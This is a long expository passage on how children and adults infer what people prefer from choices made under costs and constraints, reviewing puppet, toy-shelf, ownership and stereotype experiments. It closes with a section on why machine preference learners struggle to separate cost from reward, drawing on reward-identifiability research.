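Across the two versions, 25 of 32 children answered correctly. If all of them had been guessing, 25 or more would have been right only about once in a thousand tries, so the evidence is much stronger than in the Ernie experiment. Assuming that treats belong in high places wouldn't have helped the children answer correctly either, because the question was about the puppets.

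Children could still have answered correctly without reasoning about costs. In both versions, the puppet who couldn't climb was the one with a single favourite. Some children may have thought that a puppet who likes everything is also good at everything, and so decided that the other puppet couldn't climb. Researchers could check this by keeping both treats on the short box throughout. The puppets' choices would then give no evidence about climbing, so children who were reasoning about costs should guess.

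### Setting up a revealing choice

Children of this age can also arrange a situation so that an agent's choice will be informative. In the third experiment, the experimenter told each child which treat a puppet preferred and said that nobody knew whether the puppet could climb the tall box. The child then decided which treat to put on each box to find out. Of the 16 children who placed the treats, 14 put the favourite on the tall box.

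If the favourite is on the short box, it has both the higher reward and the lower cost, so the puppet will take it however well he climbs. If it is on the tall box, he should climb only when

R(favourite) − R(other) > C(tall) − C(short)

His tastes determine the left-hand side and his climbing ability affects the right, so his ability can now affect what he does. The test is more informative when a puppet climbs the tall box, because this shows that he can. If he stays on the short one, he may be a poor climber, or he may not like his favourite enough to make the effort.

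Children might have put the favourite on the tall box just because they thought treats belong up high, so in the fourth experiment the experimenter placed one treat on each box. Cookie Monster now preferred cookies and Grover preferred crackers, and the children chose which puppet to send in to find out who could climb. Twelve of 16 sent the puppet whose favourite was on the tall box. They may have thought only that a puppet has to want something before he will climb for it, but that is most of what the utility account requires in this case.

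Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple. Children had to distinguish only two preferences and two levels of ability, and the experimenter always gave them information about one so that they could infer the other. The experiments therefore don't show whether children can infer costs and rewards together, as adults did with the maps of blue and pink terrain. They also don't show that younger children would fail. The researchers chose five- and six-year-olds because pilot work suggested that they could keep track of everything in the hardest tasks.

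### Choosing from a box

When Squirrel, the puppet, took five discs from a box of toys, every toy was equally easy to take, so his options did not differ in cost. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman varied the mix of toys in the box. They argue in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* that children infer a preference when the toys someone takes don't match the mix in the box. They found that children did not infer a preference merely because the person took the same kind of toy every time, spent time with it or paid it happy attention.

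Much younger children seem to do this too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a version with 18- to 24-month-olds, who watched an adult take five toys of a kind that made up either 18% or 82% of the box. Balakrishnan's (2012) *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences* reports that the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was rare.

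Ma and Xu made the test harder by using toys that the children found boring. As Lucas and colleagues describe the study, 16-month-olds watched someone take a boring toy six times. When most of the other available toys were exciting, the children later offered the person a boring toy 44% of the time. When all the available toys were boring, they did so only 9% of the time and otherwise offered the exciting toy. Balakrishnan describes the study as showing that children can make this inference by the age of two, so the result for 16-month-olds may be less secure.

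Children also draw conclusions about the option an agent skips. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a puppet always took toy A over toy C and usually took toy B over toy C. Four-year-olds then compared each toy with a new one they had never seen the puppet choose or refuse. They picked toy A over the new toy in 82% of their answers and toy B in 57%, but toy C in only 36%. So when there is no obstacle, children seem to treat skipping something as a mild sign of dislike. Most of the children who watched Ernie drew the opposite conclusion about the treat he skipped, as they should if they took the climb into account.

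A study by Doan, Friedman and Denison, *Can preschoolers use probability to infer others' desires?*, contradicts the simple rule that people want rare things, although that rule would explain Squirrel. The researchers told 60 three-year-olds about two characters who each got a red gumball, one from a machine with mostly red gumballs and the other from a machine with mostly purple ones. When asked who had wanted a red one, most children chose the character who went to the mostly red machine, although a red gumball was less likely to come from the other machine. This makes sense because the characters could choose a machine but not a gumball. Children who were instead asked who had known they would get a red gumball didn't show this pattern, so the first group weren't just matching a red gumball to a red machine.

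Balakrishnan studied how children interpret an agent whose choices conflict with its feelings. An armadillo puppet called Andy drew the same kind of toy from a jar five times, saying either "yay!" or "yuck!" each time, and 64 children aged three to five then gave him a toy that he liked. Andy's draws were puzzling when he kept drawing a rare toy and saying "yuck!" Balakrishnan concluded that children used both the mix in the jar and Andy's reactions, but each of the four groups had only 16 children, and the overall difference between the happy and disgusted versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

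*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) cites the work of Kushnir and of Lucas as part of the evidence that people are "adept at inferring preferences from behaviour". This is a fair summary for choices among toys that are equally easy to take. Children find it harder to infer preferences when a better toy is in plain view but the agent can't have it.

### Toys that are out of reach, unknown or someone else's

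In *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, three- and four-year-olds who saw an agent choose a worse toy inferred that it preferred that toy. A second experiment added a physical constraint that could explain why the agent hadn't chosen the better one. With this constraint, children aged five and older were less inclined to think that the agent preferred the worse toy.

This seems late, given that three- and four-year-olds drew weaker conclusions about Squirrel when his box held only discs. That task may be easier because the child can see that there is nothing else to take, whereas a child who sees two toys, one of them on a high shelf, has to realise that the agent could have taken only one.

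A third experiment compared several kinds of constraint. Physical constraints affect what the agent can reach, epistemic constraints affect what it knows, and socio-moral constraints affect what it is allowed to do. For example, the agent may not be allowed to take the better toy because it belongs to someone else. The table shows which of these constraints changed people's inferences.

| Kind of constraint | Five- and six-year-olds | Adults |
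|---|---|---|
| Physical | Took it into account | Took it into account |
| Epistemic | Had difficulty with it | Took it into account |
| Socio-moral (ownership) | Took it into account | Did not take it into account |

The researchers conclude that people have several specific notions of constraint rather than one general one. This fits poorly with the naive utility calculus, which treats a high shelf and a rule against taking other people's toys as two sources of cost. The calculation could still be general if children have to learn what counts as a cost, just as infants may have to learn about danger. But cost can't explain why an agent leaves a toy it doesn't know about, since getting the toy might take almost no effort. A child also has to think about the agent's beliefs, which may be why epistemic constraints are harder.

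The adults' answers about ownership are the most surprising part of the table, but they could be reasonable. Taking a toy that belongs to someone else is wrong but not impossible. Adults may have thought that someone who badly wanted the better toy could have asked for it, so leaving it is still some evidence about what that person wanted. Children may see the rule as closer to an absolute barrier.

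In *Children use ownership to understand actions and preferences*, Pesowski, at the University of Waterloo, found that two- and three-year-olds generally kept to their own things when choosing for themselves. Three-year-olds did not predict that other people would do the same, but four-year-olds did. By the age of five, children predicted that people would leave someone else's property alone even when they preferred it. They evidently understood that a person can want one thing and take another. However, they already knew what the person preferred and only had to predict the choice, and inferring a preference from a choice is a further step.

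Children were also less likely to expect a person to prefer the more attractive object when Pesowski gave them information about ownership. But hearing that the person owned an object had no more effect than hearing that someone connected with the person owned it. This suggests that some children were associating people with objects rather than working out what each person was free to take.

### Doubting one preference and inferring the other

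A child who no longer thinks an agent prefers the worse toy may just have gone back to assuming the agent likes what most people like.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer the nicer of two toys, valuing it at 4 and the other at 2, and that the remaining 20% have these values the other way round. An observer sees someone take the worse toy. If κ is 1, the observer's conclusion should depend on the cost of the nicer toy as follows:

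| Extra cost of the nicer toy | Chance that the person prefers the nicer toy |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

As the cost of the nicer toy rises, the figure climbs back to the observer's initial 80% but never goes above it.

When a child must say which toy an agent prefers and names the nicer one that was out of reach, the child may have inferred an unfulfilled wish, but a child who had learned nothing from the agent's behaviour would probably give the same answer. Ma and Xu's toddlers, for example, had no reason to think that the person's taste was unusual when only boring toys were available, and most of them offered the toy that they liked themselves.

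In the Ernie experiment, some children saw Ernie prefer the banana and others saw him prefer the watermelon, so assumptions about which fruit people usually like could not have produced the overall result. This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test of whether children can infer from an agent's behaviour that it preferred the option it skipped. It is also one of the weaker ones statistically, because 12 of 16 is a small margin. In addition, children could have got the answer from the treat's position on the tall box.

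Other researchers have measured suspended judgement directly. *The Role of Alternatives in Children’s Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, for instance, examined whether 133 children aged 5 to 12 would refrain from inferring that someone whose choice was constrained prefers what they took. This keeps researchers from mistaking a return to earlier assumptions for a new inference.

Assumptions about what people like can also lead children to ignore constraints. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children’s Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, 246 children aged 5 to 10 judged choices that fit a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. Most took these choices as a sign of preference even when there was no other option.

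### When two agents refuse to help

Helping someone is also an option that an agent can skip. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), children learned about two agents who refused to help, one more competent than the other. The children said the less competent agent was nicer.

The bounds from the utility calculus explain this. Suppose helping would cost the competent agent 2 and the less competent agent 7, and either could value helping at anything from 0 to 10. If both refuse, the competent agent must value helping at less than 2, while the other could value it at anything below 7. If every value within those bounds is equally likely, the averages are 1 and 3.5, so the less competent agent is probably the nicer of the two.

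Although the children thought that the less competent agent was nicer, they still preferred the more competent one. A generally good impression of one agent can't easily explain this result, since it should have affected both judgements in the same way. Because these children judged ability and kindness separately, there is also reason to doubt that children in the climbing experiment may have assumed that a puppet with one good quality would have others.

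Toddlers in the same study could tell agents apart by the time and effort the agents spent on a task, and children preferred agents who needed less of both. A similar preference might explain why the 16-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study reached for the helper on the steep hill. They might have liked that helper for being strong enough to push a boulder up the hill, rather than for helping, so the researchers designed a second experiment to separate the two explanations.

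The judgement about niceness is the best evidence that children treat a refusal to help differently when helping is hard than when it is easy. But it compares two agents, and doesn't require children to think that the less competent agent wanted to help. An agent who values helping at 3.5 and faces an effort of 7 is nicer than one who values it at 1, but may still be content to do nothing.

### Known costs and hidden ones

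The studies differ in how much children had to work out for themselves:

| Study | Age | What children heard or saw about costs, ability or preference | What they had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, Ernie | 5–6 | Cost: the tall box tires Ernie | Which treat he prefers | 12 of 16 correct |
| Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, two climbers | 5–6 | Preference: what each puppet likes. Ability: one of them can't climb the tall box | Which puppet can't climb | 25 of 32 correct |
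| Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, placing treats | 5–6 | Preference: the puppet's favourite. Cost: the tall box is hard to climb | Where to put the treats to reveal his ability | 14 of 16 correct |
| Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, choosing a puppet | 5–6 | Preference: each puppet's favourite. Ability: one of them can't climb the tall box | Which puppet to send in | 12 of 16 correct |
| *Young children infer preferences from a single action* | 5 and over | Constraint: a physical reason for leaving the better toy | Whether the agent prefers the worse toy | Less likely to say so than without the constraint |
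| *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* | 3–4 | Choice set: the toys in the box | Which toy Squirrel likes | Stronger inference when the toy was rare |
| Doan and colleagues | 3 | Choice set: the mix in each machine | Who wanted a red gumball | Mostly the visitor to the mostly red machine |
| *Not So Innocent* | Young children | Ability: one refuser is more competent | Which refuser is nicer | The less competent one |

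In almost every case, the researchers told or showed children what was limiting the agent. The experiment with two climbers comes closest to asking them to discover a hidden cost, because the puppets' actions didn't directly reveal which of them couldn't climb. But the children already knew that the tall box was hard to climb and that one puppet couldn't manage it, so they only had to work out which one. These studies are therefore good evidence that children can correct for a cost they know about, but much weaker evidence that they would think of one unprompted.

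The studies also sampled children from only a few places. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues recruited children at a museum in Boston, Balakrishnan worked with families around Berkeley, and the studies by Pesowski and by Doan and colleagues come from Waterloo. Children elsewhere may learn at different ages which costs matter, especially for things like ownership, where the rules vary.

Children's inferences can depend heavily on being told which option is harder. At the start of the Ernie experiment, the experimenter corrected five children who thought that the short box would be harder for him to climb. Suppose one of them had kept believing this, put the extra cost at 3, and otherwise reasoned as the utility calculus recommends. When Ernie left the banana on the tall box, this child would have seen him turn down an easy treat for a difficult one. In the earlier worked example, an observer who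 knew the true cost gave a 52% chance that Ernie preferred the banana and a 10% chance that he preferred the watermelon. This child would have given the banana 10% and the watermelon 52%.

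## When do children and adults stop correcting for constraints?

Children can describe a barrier correctly but still ignore it when inferring what someone prefers. In 2024, Amemiya and colleagues told children about a small girl choosing a toy at school. The children answered correctly 99% of the time when asked which shelf she could reach or which toys were on offer. Among those who began with a girl who could get only one toy, just 38% in one version of the task and 27% in another declined to conclude that she liked that toy better and cited the barrier as their reason.

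### Barriers that never change

People tend to explain an event by whatever was unusual about it. Amemiya and colleagues describe work by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people blamed a dropped cigarette for a dust explosion in a dusty warehouse, but blamed a spray of powder for one at a music festival where many people were smoking. Amemiya and colleagues suspected that children treat constraints the same way and overlook a barrier that is always there.

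They tested this over Zoom with 133 children aged 5 to 12. Each child heard about three girls, Bailey, Sam and Cody, each on her first day at a different school, where a teacher said she had to pick a toy. Cody's choice was always constrained. In one version, she could reach a circle toy on a short shelf but not a triangle toy on a tall one, and she took the circle. In the other, the circle was the only toy on the shelf, and the triangle appeared on the screen only when the experimenter asked whether Cody liked the circle more. Half the children heard that Bailey and Sam had faced the same constraint as Cody, and the rest heard that both had chosen freely between two toys.

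When all three girls had a toy out of reach, accuracy fell from 38% for Bailey to 11% for Cody. With about 33 children in each condition, that is a drop from roughly 13 correct answers to 4. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both age groups, from 53% to 24% among children aged 9 to 12 and from 24% to zero among those aged 5 to 8. When there was only one toy on the shelf, accuracy was 27% for both Bailey and Cody.

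Boredom probably doesn't explain the decline, because children who heard three stories about a single toy did no worse by the end. Children who had first heard about two free choices did much better on the tall shelf than children who had heard only about constrained girls. Allowing for age, their odds of a correct answer about Cody were about 34 times as high, although the estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 8 to 181). They even did better than children hearing their first story, with odds about 2.5 times as high across both versions. So hearing about free choices for comparison seems to draw children's attention to a constraint, as well as prevent the decline.

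The researchers think that the two groups were imagining different alternatives. After seeing a free choice, a child can easily imagine Cody's school putting both toys within reach. After three stories with tall shelves, the child takes the shelf for granted and starts to think about what Cody could have done. By the third story, some children said Cody could have asked the teacher for help if she had really wanted the triangle. This would also explain why the decline happened only with the tall shelf, since no effort could have produced a toy that wasn't there.

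Part of the benefit may have a more mundane explanation. The experimenter mentioned the tall shelf in every story, and children who had seen it empty twice may have been waiting for something to appear on it. This can't explain any benefit in the one-toy version, which had no tall shelf, but in that version the improvement over repeated constraints was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

An earlier conference paper, *The Role of Alternatives in Children’s Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, appears to describe the same experiment rather than a replication, since it also had 133 children, the same scripts and almost exactly the same average age. The earlier paper reports that hearing about free choices helped older children more, but the later one found no such difference when it used a score that combined the child's answer with the reason for it. The age effect in the earlier paper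 was only just significant, so it may not be real.

### Why so few children answered correctly

These scores look very poor next to the usual claim that children allow for physical constraints by the age of five. Some of the gap comes from how researchers ask the question. Earlier experiments typically used a forced choice with 16 to 20 children per group. If 30% of such a group inferred that the agent preferred what it took and everyone else guessed, the result would differ significantly from an even split only about 13% of the time with 16 children and 25% with 20. A sizeable minority of children could therefore have made this inference in those studies without researchers detecting it.

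Requiring children to give a reason lowers the scores further, especially in the one-toy version, where the child has to mention something that was missing. Children in this version were less likely to mention the constraint than those who heard about the tall shelf. But the overall pattern was the same when Amemiya and colleagues ignored the reasons, so the strict scoring has more effect on how many children pass than on which conditions they find hard.

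The question's wording can't be the whole explanation either. In pilot work for the experiment, children also inferred preferences when asked the older forced-choice question. This was partly why the researchers adopted the direct question.

The stories were also harder. The children who watched Ernie also saw him choose freely, the sort of comparison that helped in the 2024 experiment. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, the agent left the better toy. A child who sees someone take a dull toy has a reason to wonder why, and may then notice the barrier.

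Two experiments suggest how much this matters. In 2023, Amemiya and colleagues told some children almost the same three stories about girls who couldn't reach a tall shelf, but put a larger, more colourful toy on it and asked only for a yes or no. This time, 58% correctly said that Cody did not like the toy she took more than the other one, compared with 11% when the toys were equally attractive and children had to give a reason. The children were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a gap of 47 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither result gives a general rate at which children ignore constraints.

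### Stories about people who try hard

The 2023 experiments mainly tested what happens after people hear about someone who makes an effort. The participants were 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 135 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone heard two stories before the one about Cody, who took a plain yellow ball from the short shelf and left a multicoloured one on the tall shelf. Some heard about girls who jumped three times for the better toy and got it. Others heard about girls who jumped three times, failed and took the poorer toy. The rest heard about girls who took the poorer toy without trying for the better one, either because it was out of reach or because they chose freely.

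Another 120 students heard the same opening stories, but this time the multicoloured ball was inside a locked box. Cody had a ring of keys and didn't know which one fitted. The table shows how many people said she liked the yellow ball more.

| What the two earlier girls did | Children | Adults | Adults, locked box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped for the better toy and got it | 71% | 46% | 47% |
| Jumped for it and failed | 61% | 53% | 67% |
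| Took the poorer toy, with the better one out of reach | 42% | 6% | 20% |
| Took the poorer toy, with both in reach | 23% | 9% | 13% |

Without stories about effort, over 90% of adults declined to infer a preference from the tall shelf. Two short stories about jumping changed the answers of nearly half. The change carried over to the locked box, although the earlier stories included no locks. In all three groups, the difference between stories with and without effort was much larger than chance would produce (p < 0.001).

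Hearing about free choices first made no significant difference here, which seems to conflict with the 2024 result. But the children's answers went in the same direction as in 2024 (23% against 42%), and the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The adults had almost no room to improve. The children's 23% is also notable because the girls in those stories had freely chosen the plainer toy, so a child who thought that Cody shared those girls' tastes should have been more willing to say that she preferred the yellow ball.

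Every participant heard a story, so the experiments can't show how much the stories about effort raised the figures and how much the other stories lowered them. The same narrator told the stories and then immediately asked about Cody, so participants may have taken the stories as a hint to focus on effort. Amemiya and colleagues suggest checking this by adding a delay or using a different experimenter.

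The researchers didn't preregister the design or analysis and describe the work as exploratory. They aimed for about 30 people in each condition, which is enough to detect only large effects. The adults were all students at one university, and most of the children lived in the United States, where stories about succeeding through effort are especially popular. The finding held in three separate samples, which makes a fluke unlikely, but the same group collected all three using nearly identical stories.

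### Does it matter whether trying works?

Walker and colleagues argue that people can reasonably infer something from a constrained action if the actor could have acted otherwise. Amemiya and colleagues therefore predict that people should infer more about what Cody wants from her failure to jump if jumping works in the story, because the tall shelf is then not much of a barrier. They should infer less if jumping fails, because the barrier then looks more serious.

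The results don't show this pattern. Children were 10 percentage points more likely to infer a preference after the successful stories than after the failed ones, but adults were less likely to do so in both experiments, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When the three comparisons are pooled, the odds of inferring a preference after success are 0.78 times the odds after failure, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 1.41. There could still be a small effect in the predicted direction, but probably not a large one.

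The researchers also asked whether getting the multicoloured ball would have been "a little hard" or "really hard". Among the children, 45% said "really hard" after hearing that jumping worked, compared with 90% after hearing that it failed. So the stories changed what children believed about the shelf, but those beliefs were unrelated to whether they inferred a preference. With the locked box, between 17% and 20% of adults said "really hard" whichever stories they had heard, yet the share inferring a preference ranged from 13% to 67%.

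This is good evidence against the idea that people infer a preference because they think the barrier is easy to overcome. Amemiya and colleagues propose instead that stories about effort lead people to expect anyone who wants something to be seen trying for it. Cody isn't trying, so people conclude that she is happy with what she has.

However, an observer could reach the same conclusion by Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of children would prefer the multicoloured ball, and a child who prefers it will try to get it with probability t. If children who prefer the yellow ball never try, the chance that Cody prefers yellow, given that she didn't try, is

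0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − t))

If half of the children who want the ball would try for it, this comes to 33%. If three-quarters would, it is 50%, and if nine in ten would, it is 71%. An observer who starts with no idea what t is, and then hears about two girls who tried, should estimate t at 75%. Whether the girls succeeded doesn't affect this estimate, because it depends only on whether people who want something try to get it.

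So the results count against a version of Walker and colleagues' argument based on how strong the barrier is, but not against every account in which observers reason sensibly from their beliefs. To find out whether the stories about effort changed a belief or made people reason worse, researchers could ask participants how many children who wanted the ball would have tried to get it. If the stories raised this estimate, and people's answers about Cody followed from it, the stories would have changed a belief. If the answers changed but the estimate did not, the stories would have made people reason worse. Morris and Larrick made a similar check when they repeated the Castro study.

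### Choices that fit a stereotype

An observer's existing beliefs about a group can also affect whether a constraint seems to matter. *Children acknowledge physical constraints less when actors behave stereotypically* (Amemiya, Mortenson and colleagues, 2021) compared choices that fitted a gender stereotype with choices that were neutral or went against one. Children inferred preferences more often from the stereotypical choices, whether or not the person had been free to choose.

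*Stereotypes Decrease Children’s Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, which seems to be an earlier report on the same 246 children, gives more detail about age. Five- and six-year-olds tended to ignore constraints about equally for stereotypical and neutral choices, while nine- and ten-year-olds ignored them more for stereotypical ones. Children generally got better at allowing for constraints with age, so the older ones seem to have learned to do this but failed to when a stereotype readily explained the choice.

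A child who says that a girl likes the doll she was given may not be inferring this from her choice. If the child already believes that 90% of girls prefer dolls to trucks, the child will say she likes the doll even after fully allowing for the constraint. This child is overgeneralising about girls rather than misreading a choice, so pointing out that the girl had no alternative would not correct the mistake.

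A control group could test whether children treat a constrained choice as evidence of preference. Children in this group would hear about a girl who hasn't chosen anything yet, and say which toy she likes. If they name the doll less often than children who see her take it when it is the only toy on the shelf, children are treating the constrained choice as evidence. If both groups name it equally often, seeing the choice made no difference to their answers.

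The two mistakes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a child sees girls playing with dolls in homes and classrooms that offer them little else. If the child takes this as a sign of what girls like, the child will come to believe the stereotype, and that belief will lead the child to mistake the next constrained choice for a free one.

### Are these inferences mistaken?

The children who said that Cody could have asked the teacher had a point, since someone who badly wanted the triangle might have asked. But Cody may also have liked both toys equally and taken the one that was easier to get.

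Whether the inference is mistaken therefore depends on how often children have no favourite. Suppose a child with a favourite values it at 4 and the other toy at 2, and a child without one values both at 3. Cody follows the noisy choice rule with κ = 1, and getting the triangle costs her something extra. The table shows the chance that she prefers the circle, given that she took it.

| Extra cost of getting the triangle | If a third of children like both equally | If every child has a favourite |
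|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| 1 | 49% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 50% |

In both columns, the remaining children with a favourite are equally likely to prefer either toy. If ties are common, even a small cost brings the chance that Cody likes the circle more below half, so "yes" is the wrong answer. If ties are rare, a child who says "yes" has made a reasonable guess unless asking for help is very costly. Someone who thinks the chance is 58% and someone who is certain may give the same yes-or-no answer, so asking how sure they are would be more informative.

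In the 2023 stories, Bailey jumped for a colourful toy and Cody didn't, so Cody probably wanted hers less than Bailey wanted hers. If jumping costs 3, Bailey must have valued the colourful toy at more than 3 above the plain one. Cody's refusal shows only that the difference was less than 3 for her. She could value the multicoloured ball at 2 more than the yellow one and still not jump for it. The participants who said that she preferred the yellow ball may have confused wanting something less than another person does with not wanting it.

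None of these defences works when there is only one toy on the shelf (the bottom row of the table). In that condition, only 27% of children who hadn't first heard about free choices gave the correct answer. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that without a reason to think about alternatives, children focus on the toy in front of them and assume that people like what they have.

Even here, some of the remaining 73% may have suspended judgement without giving an acceptable reason, and some may simply have tended to say "yes" to an adult. Researchers could check for this tendency by asking half the children whether Cody likes the triangle more. If these children also say "yes", they are agreeing with the experimenter rather than inferring a preference. The tendency wouldn't explain the effect of the effort stories, though, because everyone in those experiments answered the same question.

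### Poverty and other constraints outside the laboratory

A constraint like poverty often lasts for years and usually makes things harder to get without ruling them out. These two features gave children the most trouble in the 2024 experiment. An observer can nearly always think of something a poor person could have done, and may have heard stories about someone who did it. Amemiya and colleagues give the example of children from low-income families who leave education early. Other people may conclude that these families don't value education, when they may think that further effort wouldn't benefit them.

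Telling people about a constraint may not be enough to make them correct for it. In *Thinking Structurally*, Amemiya, Mortenson and Heyman (2023) argue that people must also believe the outcome would change without the barrier. Evidence for this can come from a disadvantaged group doing better once its circumstances improve, or from a similar group in better circumstances already doing better. Ernie's two choices provide the first kind of evidence on a small scale, because he takes the banana when the climb is removed.

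People can also look for this evidence and reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers discuss a 2017 memo by James Damore, then an engineer at Google, who accepted that women in science and technology face sexism. He argued that sexism couldn't be the main cause of the gender gap because the gap remains, and sometimes grows, in more equal societies. Whether or not he was right, he had considered the constraint and disagreed about what would happen without it.

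Amemiya and Bian (2024), in *Why are there no girls?*, studied how 145 children aged five to eight explained the shortage of girls in science and technology, and tested two ways of helping them recognise societal barriers as a cause. This topic is closer to everyday life than experiments about a toy on a shelf, but explaining why a group is missing from a field is a different task from inferring what one person wants.

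Personal experience may also matter. Amemiya and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Koo and colleagues, who found that people who had become rich thought it was easier to escape poverty than people born rich did. People who have overcome a barrier can point to their own effort, and might be especially quick to assume that those still behind it are content.

All this makes it plausible that the error is common outside the laboratory, but we can't estimate how common from stories that researchers wrote to produce it. A better study would randomly sample choices that people saw during an ordinary week. Researchers would ask these observers what each person wanted, without mentioning any constraint, then find out what that person chose once the constraint was gone. In a workplace canteen, for example, they could ask colleagues about someone who took the salad after the curry had run out, and offer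 that person both dishes the next day.

For poverty, lotteries could provide the comparison. Before a city gives free travel passes or school places to randomly chosen applicants, researchers could ask other residents to predict how the winners' choices will change. Residents who mistake a lack of money for a lack of interest should predict too small a change. The difference between their predictions and what the winners did would measure the size of the mistake, at least about people who wanted the help enough to apply.

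## What does a machine need in order to separate cost from reward?

A *preference learner* is a machine that estimates what people want from what they do. Suppose a household robot is a preference learner and has only a record of which fruit Ann took each day. Her apple has a utility of 2 and the banana behind the barrier has a utility of −1, so under the noisy choice rule (with κ set to 1) she takes the apple about 95% of the time. If the robot's model has no term for cost, the rewards that best fit this record make the banana worth 3 less to her than the apple, when it is actually worth 5 more, because the cost of the climb is counted as a dislike of bananas.

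A longer record would only make the robot more confident in the wrong figure. If someone took the barrier away, Ann would choose the banana more than 99% of the time, but the robot would still put the chance at 5%. If it then fetched apples for her and added the ones she ate to its record, it would reinforce its own mistake. The robot would serve Ben well, but only because he happens to prefer apples.

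### When the difference doesn't matter

The robot's figures predict Ann's choices well as long as the barrier stays where it is. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove a similar result about shoppers who ignore some of the products on sale. An economist can model these shoppers as considering every product but getting very little utility from the ones they ignore. This model predicts the same purchases as a model in which shoppers ignore those products. It also gives the same amount of money needed to compensate each shopper for a price change, provided the new prices don't affect which products people consider.

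An economist who sees poor sales of a fuel-efficient car can work out how a tax would affect buyers without knowing whether they dislike the car or have never heard of it. But the economist would need to know which is true to predict the effect of an advertising campaign. A household robot also usually needs to know why people don't choose something, because much of its work is putting things within their reach.

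### Why a cost term is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give the model a separate reward and cost for each option. But the noisy choice rule uses only the difference between the two. If you add any number k to both the reward R and the cost C of an option, then

(R + k) − (C + k) = R − C

so the option's utility stays the same, and so does the chance of every choice. Using a different k for each option would make no difference either. A record of choices from this one situation, however long, therefore can't reveal the reward of any option. Ann and Ben are an example. If you add 7 to the reward and cost of Ben's banana, you get Ann's.

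Separating cost from reward is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether the data could in principle single out one explanation among those considered. Ng and Russell (2000) showed that the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero for everything is always a solution, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to behave differently.

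Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or measuring all rewards in different units, never changes what an agent does. But Ann's and Ben's rewards would lead to different choices if the barrier came down. Amin and Singh call this second kind of ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability* because a better experiment could resolve it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about rewards, even in unlimited amounts. If a person chooses by the noisy rule, records of their behaviour contain no information about the reward of anything they had no way to reach. This ambiguity is often harmless if the machine will act in the same environment, but it can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose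 a locked gate stands between Ann and the banana, so that pushing the gate leaves her outside. The machine may learn from her behaviour what pushing the gate and staying outside is worth to her, but not what pushing it and getting through is worth. Once someone unlocks the gate, only the value of getting through matters, and the machine could have learned almost any value for that. This result depends on letting the reward of an action vary with where the action leads. A model that gives bananas one reward, however Ann gets them, can use evidence from other places where she could reach one.

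Ann may also be bad at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's rewards into actions, including their biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is unknown. Ann might love bananas and find the climb hard. She might want nothing and take apples out of habit. Or her tastes might be the opposite of what her choices suggest, because she always picks the option she likes least.

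That last explanation is absurd, but a machine can't rule it out by watching her in more situations, because someone who minimises −R behaves exactly like someone who maximises R. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since reversing every sign adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than some of the absurd ones. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that machines will need such assumptions too. The naive utility calculus includes several, such as that agents try to get what they want and that effort is normally a cost.

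### Two situations that reveal a preference

Under those assumptions, one extra situation is enough to tell Ann from Ben. Suppose the robot puts the banana next to the apple, so that each costs 1. The costs cancel, so the difference in utility equals the difference in reward. Subtracting the difference in utility with the barrier in place from this difference gives the extra cost of the climb.

| | Banana's utility minus apple's, behind the barrier | Banana's utility minus apple's, side by side | Banana's reward minus apple's | Extra cost of the climb |
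|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Ben | −3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Adding k to both reward and cost now changes the robot's predictions, because the robot treats the two costs as equal when the fruits are side by side. If it added 7 to the reward of Ben's banana, it would predict that he takes the banana, but he usually doesn't.

The robot would need to observe many choices to estimate the exact differences, but it can learn the ordering quickly. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that a person is like Ann or like Ben. If the person takes the banana when the fruits are side by side, the probability that they are like Ann rises to 89%. If they take the apple, the probability that they are like Ben rises to 99%.

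People's occasional mistakes help a machine estimate how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always chose the better option would reveal only which one they preferred, whereas the frequency of mistakes shows how close the two are in value. Skalse and colleagues found that, for this reason, noisy comparisons leave less about a person's preferences undetermined than perfect ones do, although this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula that the machine assumes.

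### What human observers add

Human observers face the same algebra, and they get around it by using information from outside the choice itself. Each kind of information has a counterpart in machines:

| What an observer uses | Machine counterpart | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how tiring actions are | A physics simulator, or a fixed cost for each kind of action | The person may enjoy the action |
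| The same agent facing different costs | Records from several environments | The person's tastes may have changed in between |
| Knowledge of what the agent can do | An estimate of each person's ability | The machine may assume that everyone is equally able |
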